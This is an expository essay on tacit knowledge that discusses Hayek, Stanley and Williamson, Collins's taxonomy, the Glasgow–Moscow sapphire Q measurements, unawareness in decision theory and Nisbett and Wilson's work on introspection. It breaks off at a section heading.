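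Hayek argues that there is a limit to how much of itself a mind can explain, but his argument does not imply that any particular part is impossible to explain. He later made much the same point in *Rules, Perception and Intelligibility* (1962). A mind always follows some rules that it cannot state at the time, but there need not be any particular rule that it could never state. If it learnt to state one of them, it would be relying on further rules that it could not yet state.

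On Hayek's view, the registrar cannot fully explain how the doctor's mind works either, because her brain is no more complex than his. She could still discover that he relies on eyelids. Hayek also allowed that people can explain the general principle on which a mind works without being able to work out the details.

The argument has more force if she keeps asking why. Suppose she asks why half-closed eyelids look ill to the doctor and not just sleepy. On Hayek's theory, the answer depends on how he distinguishes all the faces he has learnt to tell apart, and he could never state all of this. He can therefore report the factors faithfully without being able to explain why each had the effect it did.

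### Knowing how as knowing a fact

Stanley and Williamson also argued that Ryle was wrong to separate knowing how from knowing facts. Philosophers call their position intellectualism. Part of their evidence is grammatical. Someone who knows where to buy a newspaper knows, of some place, that it is a place to buy one. Someone who knows when to leave knows, of some time, that it is the time to leave. They thought that "knows how" works in the same way:

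Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, under a practical mode of presentation, that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride a bicycle.

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A man might look into a mirror, mistake it for a window, and see someone whose trousers are on fire. He would believe that *that man's* trousers are on fire, but not that *his own* are. Both beliefs are about the same man and trousers, but only the second would make him reach for water. Similarly, Hannah might watch a cyclist and learn that this is a way for her to ride, yet still fall off because she does not think of that fact practically.

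Critics objected to both parts of the theory. Ian Rumfitt pointed out that French speakers say that someone *sait nager*, literally "knows to swim", with no word for "how". English grammar may therefore be a poor guide to what a swimmer knows. John Koethe argued that thinking of a way of riding practically seems to require knowing how to ride, which the theory was meant to explain. Stanley and Williamson did not define the practical mode of presentation in other terms. They argued that philosophers already need modes of presentation to explain cases like the burning trousers, and that a practical one is no more mysterious than the way people think of themselves.

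If they are right, a cyclist can in one sense tell the fact she knows to someone who cannot ride. She can point to a rider and say, "That is a way for you to do it." The swimming instructor told the beginner much the same, but the beginner did not come to know it practically, and nothing she could add would have guaranteed that he did.

Intellectualism therefore gives only limited support to the weak sense. Malik notes that Neuweg's weak concept is compatible with intellectualism, since an observer may be able to put the cyclist's skill into propositions. But an intellectualist can also accept that some facts are of no practical use to a person until she has learnt them by practice. Even if knowing how is knowing a fact, one person may not be able to pass it on to another by describing it.

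### Showing what one knows

Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton look for a middle position in *Tacit Knowledge* (2013). They ask why we should call what the doctor knows "knowledge" if nobody can say anything about it, or "tacit" if somebody can say what it is. They answer that he can express it by demonstration, but not in words that make sense apart from the situation. For example, he can hold a photograph of the girl next to one of a tired but healthy child and say, "When the eyes look like this, and not like that, I worry."

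This counts as knowledge because it can be right or wrong. The doctor applies the same distinction to other children, and a colleague can correct him if he misapplies it. It is tacit because "like this" means nothing without the child or her picture. Thornton gives the example of recognising a raincoat by how the sleeve, shoulder and colour go together. The owner may attend closely to those features without knowing a tailor's words for them, so a person can be aware of a feature they cannot name.

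Chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, also learn partly by demonstration. A newly qualified sexer may sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy, and after years of practice sexers reach 1000 to 1400 an hour with 98% accuracy. R. D. Martin's history of the trade describes students learning from diagrams, which they later stopped needing, although some writers suggest that even the sexers cannot explain how they do it. The sexer must judge at once, because handling the chick changes the cue she is looking for. This makes the cue easier to show than to describe, but no part of it seems impossible to describe.

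Demonstration does not always require being present. Strangers on other continents could detect signs of sickness in the photographs of the Swedish volunteers. If the doctor can teach by pointing to a photograph and saying "like this", he can print the photograph in a textbook, and the knowledge then seems explicit by the usual definition, which includes diagrams. Gascoigne and Thornton could reply that a reader still has to learn which feature "like this" refers to, since two photographs differ in countless ways. But a caption such as "look at the eyelids" would narrow the possibilities.

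The requirement that words be free of context is also very strict. "She was worse an hour ago" makes no sense to someone who does not know who is speaking, about whom, and when, but nobody would call what it says tacit knowledge. This is why Gascoigne and Thornton add that tacit knowledge is practical. It is the ability to make the right judgement in the next case, so a reader can only begin to learn it from a photograph, even a well-labelled one.

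### Collins's three kinds

Collins thought people had been arguing about several things at once. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he replaced an earlier list of five kinds of tacit knowledge with three, sorted by what keeps the knowledge from becoming explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit because of how people happen to deal with one another. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, says it is tacit "for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or leave something out because they do not realise the listener needs it. They could state this knowledge fairly easily, at least a bit at a time.

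Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. A rider cannot calculate fast enough to use Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle, but Collins points out that a robot might. He also gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong as on Earth. A bicycle there would take about two and a half times as long to fall over, giving the rider more time to think. Collins concludes that scientists could in principle make this kind of knowledge explicit, even if riders could never use the result.

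Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. It includes knowing when a joke is appropriate, or how to drive in Chinese traffic. Stephen Henry, a physician writing in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), gives the example of rules for diagnosing rashes. The rules take for granted that the patient thought the rash was worth a visit, a judgment that varies between cultures, and that the doctor can tell a rash from a bruise or a burn. Collins thinks that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He allows that some genius might explain social life scientifically tomorrow, but he does not think anyone will reach such an explanation by small steps from current knowledge.

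Henry tried the scheme on a study of his own. He and his colleagues filmed routine visits to the doctor, then showed the recordings to the doctors and patients and asked about their thoughts and actions. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, meaning things that people had failed to notice during the visit. Several patients recognised features of their own way of communicating for the first time. One patient was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than the last one. Henry counts this as collective knowledge because it depends on what people expect of doctors. The study suggests that a recording can help people to say more, but it could not show how much they still left unsaid, because it counted only what they managed to say.

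Collins and Henry both say that the three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person who has them. A doctor who cannot state his reasons for a decision cannot tell by introspection whether he could state them with a little prompting or whether nobody could.

#### Objections to the division

Thornton accuses Collins of describing tasks when he means to describe knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), Thornton considers three typists who all do the same task. An experienced one knows where the keys are without thinking, a beginner looks for each key, and a machine knows nothing. Collins says that knowledge becomes more explicit when someone builds a machine to do the task or explains it scientifically. On that view, if an engineer builds a typing machine, the experienced typist's knowledge becomes less tacit, although nothing about her has changed and she may never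 hear of the machine. Thornton calls this "action at a distance".

The objection seems right if the question is what the typist can tell, because an engineer's success does not help her tell more. But Collins was mostly asking what anyone could find out and pass on. In his reply to earlier reviewers, he had already said that he was interested in how knowledge spreads between people, and that something can be tacit at one moment and explicit at another. He also admitted that he had not yet found the right way to reconcile his wish to treat knowledge as a kind of stuff, separate from human experience, with his view that only humans know anything.

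Thornton also doubts that all of Collins's examples are knowledge. In the 1970s, Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. One wire, the top lead, had to be short, and scientists who copied existing lasers made it short without realising that this mattered. Collins took this as a case of people knowing more than they realise. Thornton replies that no one seems to have known anything about the length of the lead. The length affected whether the laser worked, but the lead was short because the scientists were copying, not because they were responding to its length.

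The philosopher Charles Lowney, in the same Polanyi Society issue, objects that Collins makes bodily skill look too mechanical by comparing it to a sieve sorting stones. Lowney's own examples are a martial artist who responds well to an unfamiliar blow and a jazz musician choosing the next chord. It is hard to say whether the musician's body or her culture determines which chord is right. Collins replied that this misunderstands his scheme, because the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together in one activity. A martial artist could win by hitting his opponent's head with a baseball bat, but the community decides which moves are proper, and that would not be one of them.

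This answers Lowney's examples but makes the scheme harder to use. If every skilled act includes some collective knowledge, nobody can make the whole of any skill explicit. An observer would have to separate a skill's parts before she could say which ones someone could write down.

Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, questions whether the collective kind exists. He argues that a fully social account of how people understand and interpret one another would explain everything Collins uses collective knowledge to explain. People can learn from and adjust to one another without the group having a single body of knowledge of its own. If he is right, what a driver knows about Chinese traffic is a set of habits she picked up from other drivers, and it is less clear why these should be harder to state than other habits. Collins had earlier compared the social to gravity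 in Newton's time, which plainly had effects though nobody could see or explain it. The comparison supports taking social life seriously, but it does not show that the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to its members.

### The cost of writing things down

Economists have been more inclined to think tacit knowledge is only unstated. Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that people could write down most of the knowledge called tacit, but that doing so often costs more than it is worth. They set aside knowledge that nobody could write down because they considered it of little interest to economics.

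Writing something down for the first time can take a long time, because someone may have to invent a vocabulary and work out how the parts fit together, but copying it afterwards is quick. Suppose it would take 200 hours to write an illustrated guide to how seriously ill children look, and that the guide would cut the time needed to teach each trainee from 30 hours to 10. The time saved would equal the time spent writing after ten trainees. A surgery with one trainee a year might never write the guide, while a national training scheme probably should, even though the doctor's knowledge could be the same in both cases.

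Cowan, David and Foray add that an outsider can easily mistake written knowledge for tacit knowledge. They use "codebook" for the authoritative reference, such as a dictionary, a manual or a body of standard theory, that people need to write knowledge down and to read what others have written. They call a codebook "displaced" when members of a group have learnt it so thoroughly that they no longer consult or mention it. A visitor to a hospital ward might see the staff agree in a few words about what to do for a patient and conclude that they share some unspoken understanding, when they may all have learnt what to do from the same textbook ten years earlier.

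An observer can check for a displaced codebook by asking how people were trained and what they read. Often there will be one, but most cyclists never had a codebook, and the girl who looked ill had none of the textbook warning signs.

The cost view also risks becoming impossible to refute. If nobody has managed to write something down after decades of trying, defenders of the view can always say that the cost is very high, and an infinite cost is hard to distinguish from impossibility. The view does at least imply that people will write down more when doing so becomes cheaper or when more people need the result. If they had every incentive and still failed, that would count against it.

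Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, points out that people exploit the vague boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge in labour conflicts and to protect professional autonomy. A worker who could be replaced by someone following a manual has a reason to say that no manual could describe his job, and his employer has a reason to say that one could, so neither claim is good evidence by itself.

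Haridimos Tsoukas rejects the idea that tacit knowledge is just knowledge that no one has put into words yet. His *Do We Really Understand Tacit Knowledge?* (2003) mainly criticises Nonaka and his co-author Hirotaka Takeuchi, but the objection applies to the economists too. Nonaka and Takeuchi described a bread-making machine that kneaded dough badly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer at the manufacturer, Matsushita, trained with a hotel baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers changed the machine to imitate this motion. Nonaka and Takeuchi said that Tanaka had converted the baker's tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge.

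Tsoukas thinks that she drew attention to one feature of what the baker did but did not convert his tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. He could show that knowledge by baking but could not convey it in a phrase. On this view, which follows Polanyi, people rely on tacit knowledge to use any words at all, so putting something into words never removes the need for it.

Tsoukas seems right that Tanaka did not acquire a set of sentences equivalent to the baker's skill. But the company wanted better bread, and she had stated enough for that. Collins, who also analysed the case, thinks a machine can take over much of a master baker's work but not the judgement of how good a loaf has to be. It therefore seems more useful to ask what the description leaves out, and whether anyone needs it, than to ask whether it captures all of the baker's knowledge.

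### Coupled variables

One view is that tacit knowledge is hard to state because there is too much to write down. In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) claims that the real obstacle is that the variables are coupled, meaning that the best value of one depends on the value of another. The preprint offers arguments but no experiments.

Cheng's main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who cuts up oxen effortlessly. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the thickness of the blade, the width of the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle fibres, the force he applies, the build of the ox and the wear on the blade. The right wrist angle depends on the gap, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force used a moment before. Cheng argues that these relationships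 are continuous while rules of the form "if this, then that" are discrete, so nobody could write the knowledge down even in principle.

However, Cheng also says that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case, and that this is impossible only in practice. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and the practical one is easier to defend. Suppose that each of the seven variables has ten settings. If each variable mattered separately, a manual could cover them in 7 × 10 = 70 entries. If they are all coupled, it may need an entry for each of the 10⁷ (ten million) combinations. Writing one a minute without a break would take about 19 years. So coupling matters partly because it increases the number of entries to write.

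Coupling does not always have this effect, since a formula can describe a continuous relationship without listing every case. For a bicycle turning steadily, one formula gives the right radius for every combination of speed and lean. Cheng counts formulas among the discrete tools that cannot capture such knowledge, but this one captures it for steady turns. There may be no short formula for cutting up an ox or recognising a sick child, but Cheng does not show this, and coupling alone doesn't imply it.

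Cheng writes mainly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Training adjusts billions of numbers in these programs until their output is good enough, without anyone writing rules for what they should say. Cheng compares this to an apprentice learning by practice. The comparison is a problem for Collins, who counts building a machine that can do a task as one way of making the knowledge explicit. According to Lowney, Collins would credit a machine with tacit knowledge only if it could respond fluently in language, and thought no machine yet could. Language models now converse fluently, but nobody has written down the social knowledge that lets people do so. So building a machine that can do a task does not show that anyone has stated how to do it.

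Coupling would also make it harder for the doctor to give a useful report. Half-closed eyelids might alarm him in a girl who will not smile but not in one who has just woken up. Even if he named every factor correctly, the registrar could not predict whom he would refer next, because she would not know how each factor changes the importance of the others.

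## Why is it hard to know which factors matter?

Before the doctor can tell the registrar that the girl's eyelids alarmed him, he has to know that eyelids are a dimension, a way in which cases can differ, and that this difference affects his judgement. Children also differ in the colour of their socks and in countless other ways, and no report could cover them all. So he has to leave out nearly all of these differences, most of which he has never considered, and he can do that safely only if they don't affect his judgement.

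Laboratory science is a good place to study this problem because experimenters try to report everything that matters, and other scientists test their reports by trying to repeat the results.

### The Q of sapphire

A crystal rings when struck, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. Physicists planning new gravitational wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because a purer tone interferes less with the signal. For about 20 years a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷. Collins watched and interviewed the Glasgow group that summer, and his *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) is the fullest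 account.

The difference is easier to picture as a time. Q equals πfτ, where f is the frequency and τ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of the small crystals in these experiments, Moscow's best value means about 53 minutes and the best Western value less than seven. (Collins writes of ringing that lasts for tens of years, apparently because he reads Q as a number of seconds.)

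To measure Q, the physicists hang a sapphire cylinder 5 to 10 cm long in a loop of thread, clamp the ends of the thread, and pump the air out of the chamber. An electric field sets the crystal ringing, and a laser tracks the vibration as it fades. Any energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the reading too low, but very little could accidentally make it too high, so low readings in the West did not refute the higher ones from Moscow. Western scientists still could not tell whether the Russians had a better technique or just better crystals. The early Russian work had been connected with gyroscopes for cruise missiles, and the Russians did not discourage the idea that they had special military sapphire.

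In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon after, a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They measured no high Q on either visit. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that was supposed to be good. The Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, trying 20 different suspensions at various pressures, and never measured a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed Checkhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

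The Glasgow group carried on at a point where someone investigating telepathy would probably have given up, because they had watched Checkhov correctly predict which adjustments would make the reading better or worse. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and in mid-June, after a week's work, they measured a Q of more than 10⁸. A sapphire grown in America gave a similar result, so the high Q was not unique to Russian crystals. Later a member of the Glasgow team repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which showed that it did not require Checkhov himself.

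Checkhov's way of working had differed from the Glasgow group's in several ways. The group used to pump air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov took half as long and settled for a vacuum ten to a hundred times worse, keeping the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also made his threads as short as possible, while Glasgow's were about as long as those planned for the full-sized detectors. A short thread's natural frequencies are further apart, so one of them is less likely to coincide with the crystal's and drain its energy. Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days before he believed a value, whereas the group used to accept one if several runs in a morning agreed on it.

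He also used a fine Chinese silk thread where Glasgow had used steel piano wire. Polished tungsten wire could roughly double the Q, but only with the right degree of polish and a very exact clamp. The clamp had to grip the thread sharply where it entered, without cutting it.

The thread also needed the right amount of grease, because the crystal wobbled with too much and the thread stuck and slipped with too little. One method was to hang the crystal on a thicker thread rubbed with lard, then rehang it on the fine silk, laid in the faint track of grease the first thread had left. The other was to draw the silk across the bridge of one's nose or behind one's ear. Only some people turned out to have the right skin for this, and the Glasgow notebooks began to record whose grease was used, including a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

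Collins does not report that anyone put the old wire, the old grease and the long suspension back one at a time, so we cannot tell from this case how much each one mattered. The visits were not strictly necessary either, since an Australian group briefly mentioned in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. Collins claims only that missing tacit knowledge explains at least some of the delay.

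### Mismatched salience and unrecognised knowledge

The five kinds of knowledge that Collins later reduced to three come from this case. Scientists can pass all five to one another during a visit, although the published papers do not convey them.

| Kind | Why the reader does not get it | In the sapphire case |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The experimenter keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | Perhaps the poorer vacuum in trial runs |
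| Mismatched salience | The two sides attend to different variables, so one does not think to mention what the other does not think to ask | The very short thread |
| Ostensive | People have to see, feel or point at it, because words and pictures are not enough | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognised | The experimenter does it in a certain way without realising that this matters | Parts of the clamping, greasing and choice of thread |
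| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, as when they form sentences in their own language | Nothing, because both groups already shared the language of science |

Collins sorts these factors only roughly. He puts the vacuum and the length of the thread under concealed knowledge, mismatched salience or both, and he thinks greasing has elements of three kinds.

The short thread is the best example of mismatched salience because the Russians had published a diagram of it. The diagram, in a book by Braginsky and two colleagues, shows a crystal hanging from a very short thread, but a reader who thought the length was just a matter of convenience could easily assume that the artist had shortened the thread to fit the page. The book also mentions pork fat, yet Glasgow had been using a commercial laboratory grease. So a report can include a factor without making clear to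 readers that it matters.

The two groups could not easily have fixed this by letter, because the Russians had no reason to suspect that anyone would use a long thread and the Glasgow group had no reason to ask about thread length. The gap depended on both groups, since a student in Moscow who had only ever seen short threads could have read the diagram carelessly and lost nothing.

Unrecognised knowledge is harder to get at because no question will elicit it. If the Glasgow group had asked whether the length of the thread mattered, Checkhov could have told them at once. But suppose one man in a laboratory had always greased the thread, and he happened to have suitable skin. He could truthfully report that he drew it behind his ear, but he would see no reason to add that it was his ear in particular. Visitors may copy such a habit without either side noticing. The short top lead in the lasers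 of the 1970s spread in the same way, and Thornton's doubt about whether anyone *knew* about the lead applies here too. In either case, the report left out something that affected the result.

As a partial remedy, Collins suggests publishing how hard the experiment was. In his invented example, a team reports that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. A reader who has failed ten times then knows that she has hardly started. The team can report this without knowing which factors matter.

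### Factors that do not vary

A simple model shows why an omission can go unnoticed for years. Suppose that a decision D depends on n factors:

D = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The agent's report covers only the first k of them. If the agent has always worked with the other factors at fixed values c, the report amounts to the rule

g(x₁, …, xₖ) = f(x₁, …, xₖ, cₖ₊₁, …, cₙ)

As long as the omitted factors stay at those values, f and g agree in every case, however many factors are missing.

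Suppose the doctor sees toddlers only in the morning, and says that he refers those who have half-closed eyelids and will not smile. His judgement also depends on the time of day, since in the evening he would put the same signs down to tiredness. Here n is 3 and k is 2. If the registrar works mornings too, she can apply his rule for years without a mistake, but if she works only evenings, she will refer many children who are just tired. Because she always sees children at the same time of day, her experience gives her no reason to suspect that it matters, and she may conclude that the doctor's rule was bad. She would do better working both shifts, because she would be wrong only some of the time and might notice that her mistakes happened in the evening.

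Glasgow was in the position of the registrar who works evenings. Its threads had always been long, while the Russians' were short.

A long run of agreement between a report and past decisions is therefore weak evidence about any factor that rarely changes, which limits what an audit can show. Suppose an omitted factor departs from its usual value in one case in a hundred, independently each time. The chance that it keeps its usual value in all 100 cases is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 300 cases, it is still about 5%.

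When the rule does fail, the failure shows that something is missing but not what. The listener naturally looks among the factors in the report, since those are the ones they know about. The Glasgow group spent three weeks changing the suspension of a crystal. They had not suspected the crystal itself, because Checkhov had told them it was good. But if the Moscow notebooks were right, that crystal could not have given the result they expected.

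### Too many combinations

An experiment can have too many combinations of settings for the listener to try them all. Suppose it has 20 factors, each with two possible settings. Changing them one at a time takes only 20 runs beyond the first, but this can miss factors that matter only in combination. There are 190 pairs of factors, and 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of settings. If each run needs two and a half hours of pumping, as runs once did in Glasgow, trying every combination would take about 299 years of pumping.

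Changing one factor at a time is affordable but can mislead. In the sapphire experiment the energy losses add up, so that

1/Q = 1/Q₁ + 1/Q₂ + 1/Q₃ + …

where each term on the right is the loss from one source. Suppose the crystal alone would give a Q of 4 × 10⁸, friction in the wire alone would limit Q to 2 × 10⁷, and a poor clamp alone would limit it to 10⁸. Together they give 1.6 × 10⁷. If the experimenter perfects the clamp first, Q rises to about 1.9 × 10⁷, an improvement of 19% that she might put down to chance. If she first eliminates the friction in the wire, Q rises to 8 × 10⁷, and perfecting the clamp then multiplies it by five. The numbers are invented, but they show how a researcher could test the right factor, see almost nothing happen, and cross it off her list.

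Someone who has a working set-up has a much easier task. She can change one factor at a time, and 20 runs will show which changes spoil the result on their own. If her set-up differs from a failing one in a single factor, she can find it in at most five runs by changing half of the factors at once, checking whether the experiment still works, and halving the remaining candidates each time. A visit from someone who can already do the experiment helps partly because it makes such comparisons possible.

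Statisticians can do better still with designs that vary many factors together, but all these methods start from a list of factors. Nobody in Glasgow would have listed the experimenter's skin as a factor before seeing Checkhov rub a thread on his nose.

### Looking for what one cannot name

This difficulty appears in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something when he does not know what it is. If he knows, he has no need to look, and if he doesn't, he will not recognise it when he finds it. Socrates replies that the soul knew everything before birth and only has to remember.

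Polanyi thought in *The Tacit Dimension* that the paradox proved that if all knowledge were explicit, nobody could recognise a problem or look for its solution. Scientists do both, and they often choose good problems. Polanyi inferred that they have an inkling of something they have not yet discovered, and he counted this inkling as tacit knowledge.

Polanyi's argument proves less than he thought, because people can often state what would count as a solution without knowing the solution. The Glasgow group could say that they were looking for whatever was draining energy from the crystal, and that Q would rise when they removed it. They also had a list of places to look, based on physics. Polanyi's argument is more persuasive about how people choose where to look first. Checkhov seemed to know which tiny adjustment was worth trying. Some of that may have been a sense he could not have put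 into words, though the leader of the Glasgow group thought it came from Checkhov's earlier work.

It also helped the Glasgow group that they knew something was wrong, because their number was too low compared with the one from Moscow. A doctor who sends a sick child home may never hear what happened to her, and so may never learn that he missed something.

Tsoukas (1996), in *The Firm as a Distributed Knowledge System*, argues that nobody could list the relevant knowledge in advance. He cites Julian Orr's study of photocopier technicians. The repair manual describes the machine only in the few ways its engineers thought useful. On a call, the technician also has to find out how the customer has been using the machine, keep the customer's trust, and protect his own reputation among other technicians. Any of these may turn out to decide what he does. Tsoukas also draws on Karl Popper's argument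 that to predict an event, one must first be able to say what data the prediction needs. People cannot do this for much of social life.

This is a convincing argument against a complete list, but a partial list can still be useful. Tsoukas accepts that the purpose of a task limits which descriptions people bother with. A manual that covers nine faults in ten will save a technician a lot of time, although he cannot use it to predict which calls will involve a fault it omits.

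### Unawareness in decision theory

Economists and philosophers use "unawareness" to mean never having thought of a possibility. A doctor who gives pneumonia a 5% chance is uncertain about pneumonia but aware of it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid a driveway where he wants it. (This had happened to the economist Oliver Hart.) The man does not know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know about them.

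The usual model of knowledge in economics cannot easily describe him. It starts from a set of states, which are full descriptions of how the world might be. An event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it holds in every state he considers possible. Dekel and colleagues added unawareness to such models under three conditions:

1. Someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that he does not know.
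2. Nobody ever knows, of a specific event, that he is unaware of it.
3. Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The models usually also assume that people know whatever is true in every state. Combined with this assumption, the three conditions rule out unawareness altogether. Suppose the man is unaware of the regulations, and let S be the statement that he is unaware of them. By the third condition, he is unaware of S. By the first, he therefore does not know that he does not know S. But by the second, he does not know S in any state, so "he does not know S" is true in every state. He therefore fails to know something that is true in every state, which contradicts the assumption.

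A weaker assumption does not help much. Suppose people need only know the obvious truths about things they are aware of, such as that if it rains, it rains. Dekel and colleagues prove that under this assumption, anyone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

They trace the problem to the states, each of which is both the economist's description of how the world might be and the agent's own. A man who has never thought of the regulations cannot have a description of the world that includes them. One remedy is to give him separate states in which a statement about the regulations is neither true nor false. Others have since questioned how much the theorem rules out. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) avoids the result by using partial states and slightly weakening one of the main axioms. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended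 Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary states may well be adequate for two of them.

The second condition matters most for reports, and it is plausible whichever model is right. A doctor can know that he has probably overlooked something, but he cannot name it without thinking of it. So asking him what he has left out will reveal things he knew and did not mention, but not things he has never considered.

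The same thing can happen to software. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent, a program built on a language model, whose code ran without error but failed every test because it broke two of the project's unwritten conventions. The agent never looked for information about either convention, and its recorded reasoning contained no sign that it had noticed it was missing information.

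People can at least allow for surprises. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that her view of the world may be incomplete. She can estimate how likely she is to meet evidence she cannot explain, and how much she would gain from learning something unforeseeable. But she cannot predict what that evidence will be.

### When a new possibility appears

When someone thinks of a new possibility, she has to revise her beliefs. The standard method, Bayes' rule, covers only possibilities to which she had already given some probability. New information rules some of them out, and she divides the whole probability among the rest in their old proportions. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for the opposite case, in which the set of possibilities grows. Under this rule, she moves some probability from the old possibilities to the new one but keeps the old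 ones in the same proportions to each other.

Suppose the doctor thinks that a child's cough is due to a cold (80%), asthma (15%) or pneumonia (5%). A colleague asks whether she might have inhaled a peanut, which he had never considered. If he gives the peanut 10%, the other three share the remaining 90%:

| Explanation | Before | Peanut at 10% | Peanut at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 80% | 72% | 48% |
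| Asthma | 15% | 13.5% | 9% |
| Pneumonia | 5% | 4.5% | 3% |
| Peanut | – | 10% | 40% |

A cold remains 16 times as likely as pneumonia in every column, so the rule does not determine whether the peanut should get a probability of 10% or 40%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar limitation, because it does not determine which probabilities people should start with.

They derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main assumption for new outcomes is that someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it after discovering new possibilities, provided that both options would turn out the same if any of those possibilities occurred. In their model, a state fixes the outcome of every available act, so the number of states grows quickly. If the doctor can refer the child or send her home, and she can get better or worse, there are 2² = 4 states.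 Adding a third outcome raises this to 3² = 9. Adding a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because it splits each of the original states in two.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, and Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that people should not always keep the old proportions. In the peanut example, suppose the doctor thought the girl was three times as likely to have asthma as not, because her cough began suddenly. An inhaled peanut would explain the sudden start just as well. Once he thinks of it, he should become less confident that she has asthma, so the three-to-one ratio should fall.

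A defender could say that the ratio should stay the same only among cases with no peanut. That seems right, but it means the doctor's old belief carried a condition he had never thought of. He has to work out what his old beliefs meant before he can apply any rule to them. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes treating working out the old beliefs and applying a rule as two separate stages. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that no new rule is needed, because orthodox Bayesianism can already describe growing awareness as an increase in how finely a person can distinguish possibilities.

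Sometimes a person has thought of an act and an outcome but not of any connection between them. Karni and Vierø give the example of doctors in Panama, during the French attempt to build the canal, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. In the model, the doctors gave this connection a probability of zero until someone discovered it. They had probably never thought of the connection, though a probability of zero suggests that they had considered it and ruled it out. If anyone had asked why they put out the bowls, they could have given a complete and faithful answer that mentioned only ants.

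## Can people say what moved them to choose?

The doctors in Panama could remember why they had put out the bowls of water, but people also make many choices without first settling on a reason. When asked why, they usually still have an answer. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that these answers do not come from introspection. They agreed with Polanyi that people know more than they can tell, and added that people sometimes also report things they cannot know.

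Nisbett and Wilson thought that people can miss three things. The first is the stimulus that influenced them. In an experiment by W. R. Wilson, people followed a voice in one ear while sequences of tones played in the other. Afterwards they said they had heard no tones, and they could not tell the old sequences from new ones, yet they liked the old ones better. Like the subception experiments, this one used a stimulus people barely noticed, so it tells us little about eyelids in plain view.

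People can also fail to notice that their opinion has changed, and then they cannot say what changed it. George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including whether to bus children to other schools for racial integration. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, whom the researchers had prepared to argue the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing from the start.

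People can also be unaware of the link between an influence and their response to it. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even when he pressed them to explain how they had found it, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless, and all of them said that this hint had helped and that the moving cord had not.

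If people do not observe these links, their explanations must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people judge how plausibly one thing would cause another. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only be drawing on a general idea of why people enjoy parties, after quickly checking that her worst enemies were absent. Her answer could well be true, but apart from that check, she would have reached it the same way an outsider would.

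### Four identical pairs of stockings

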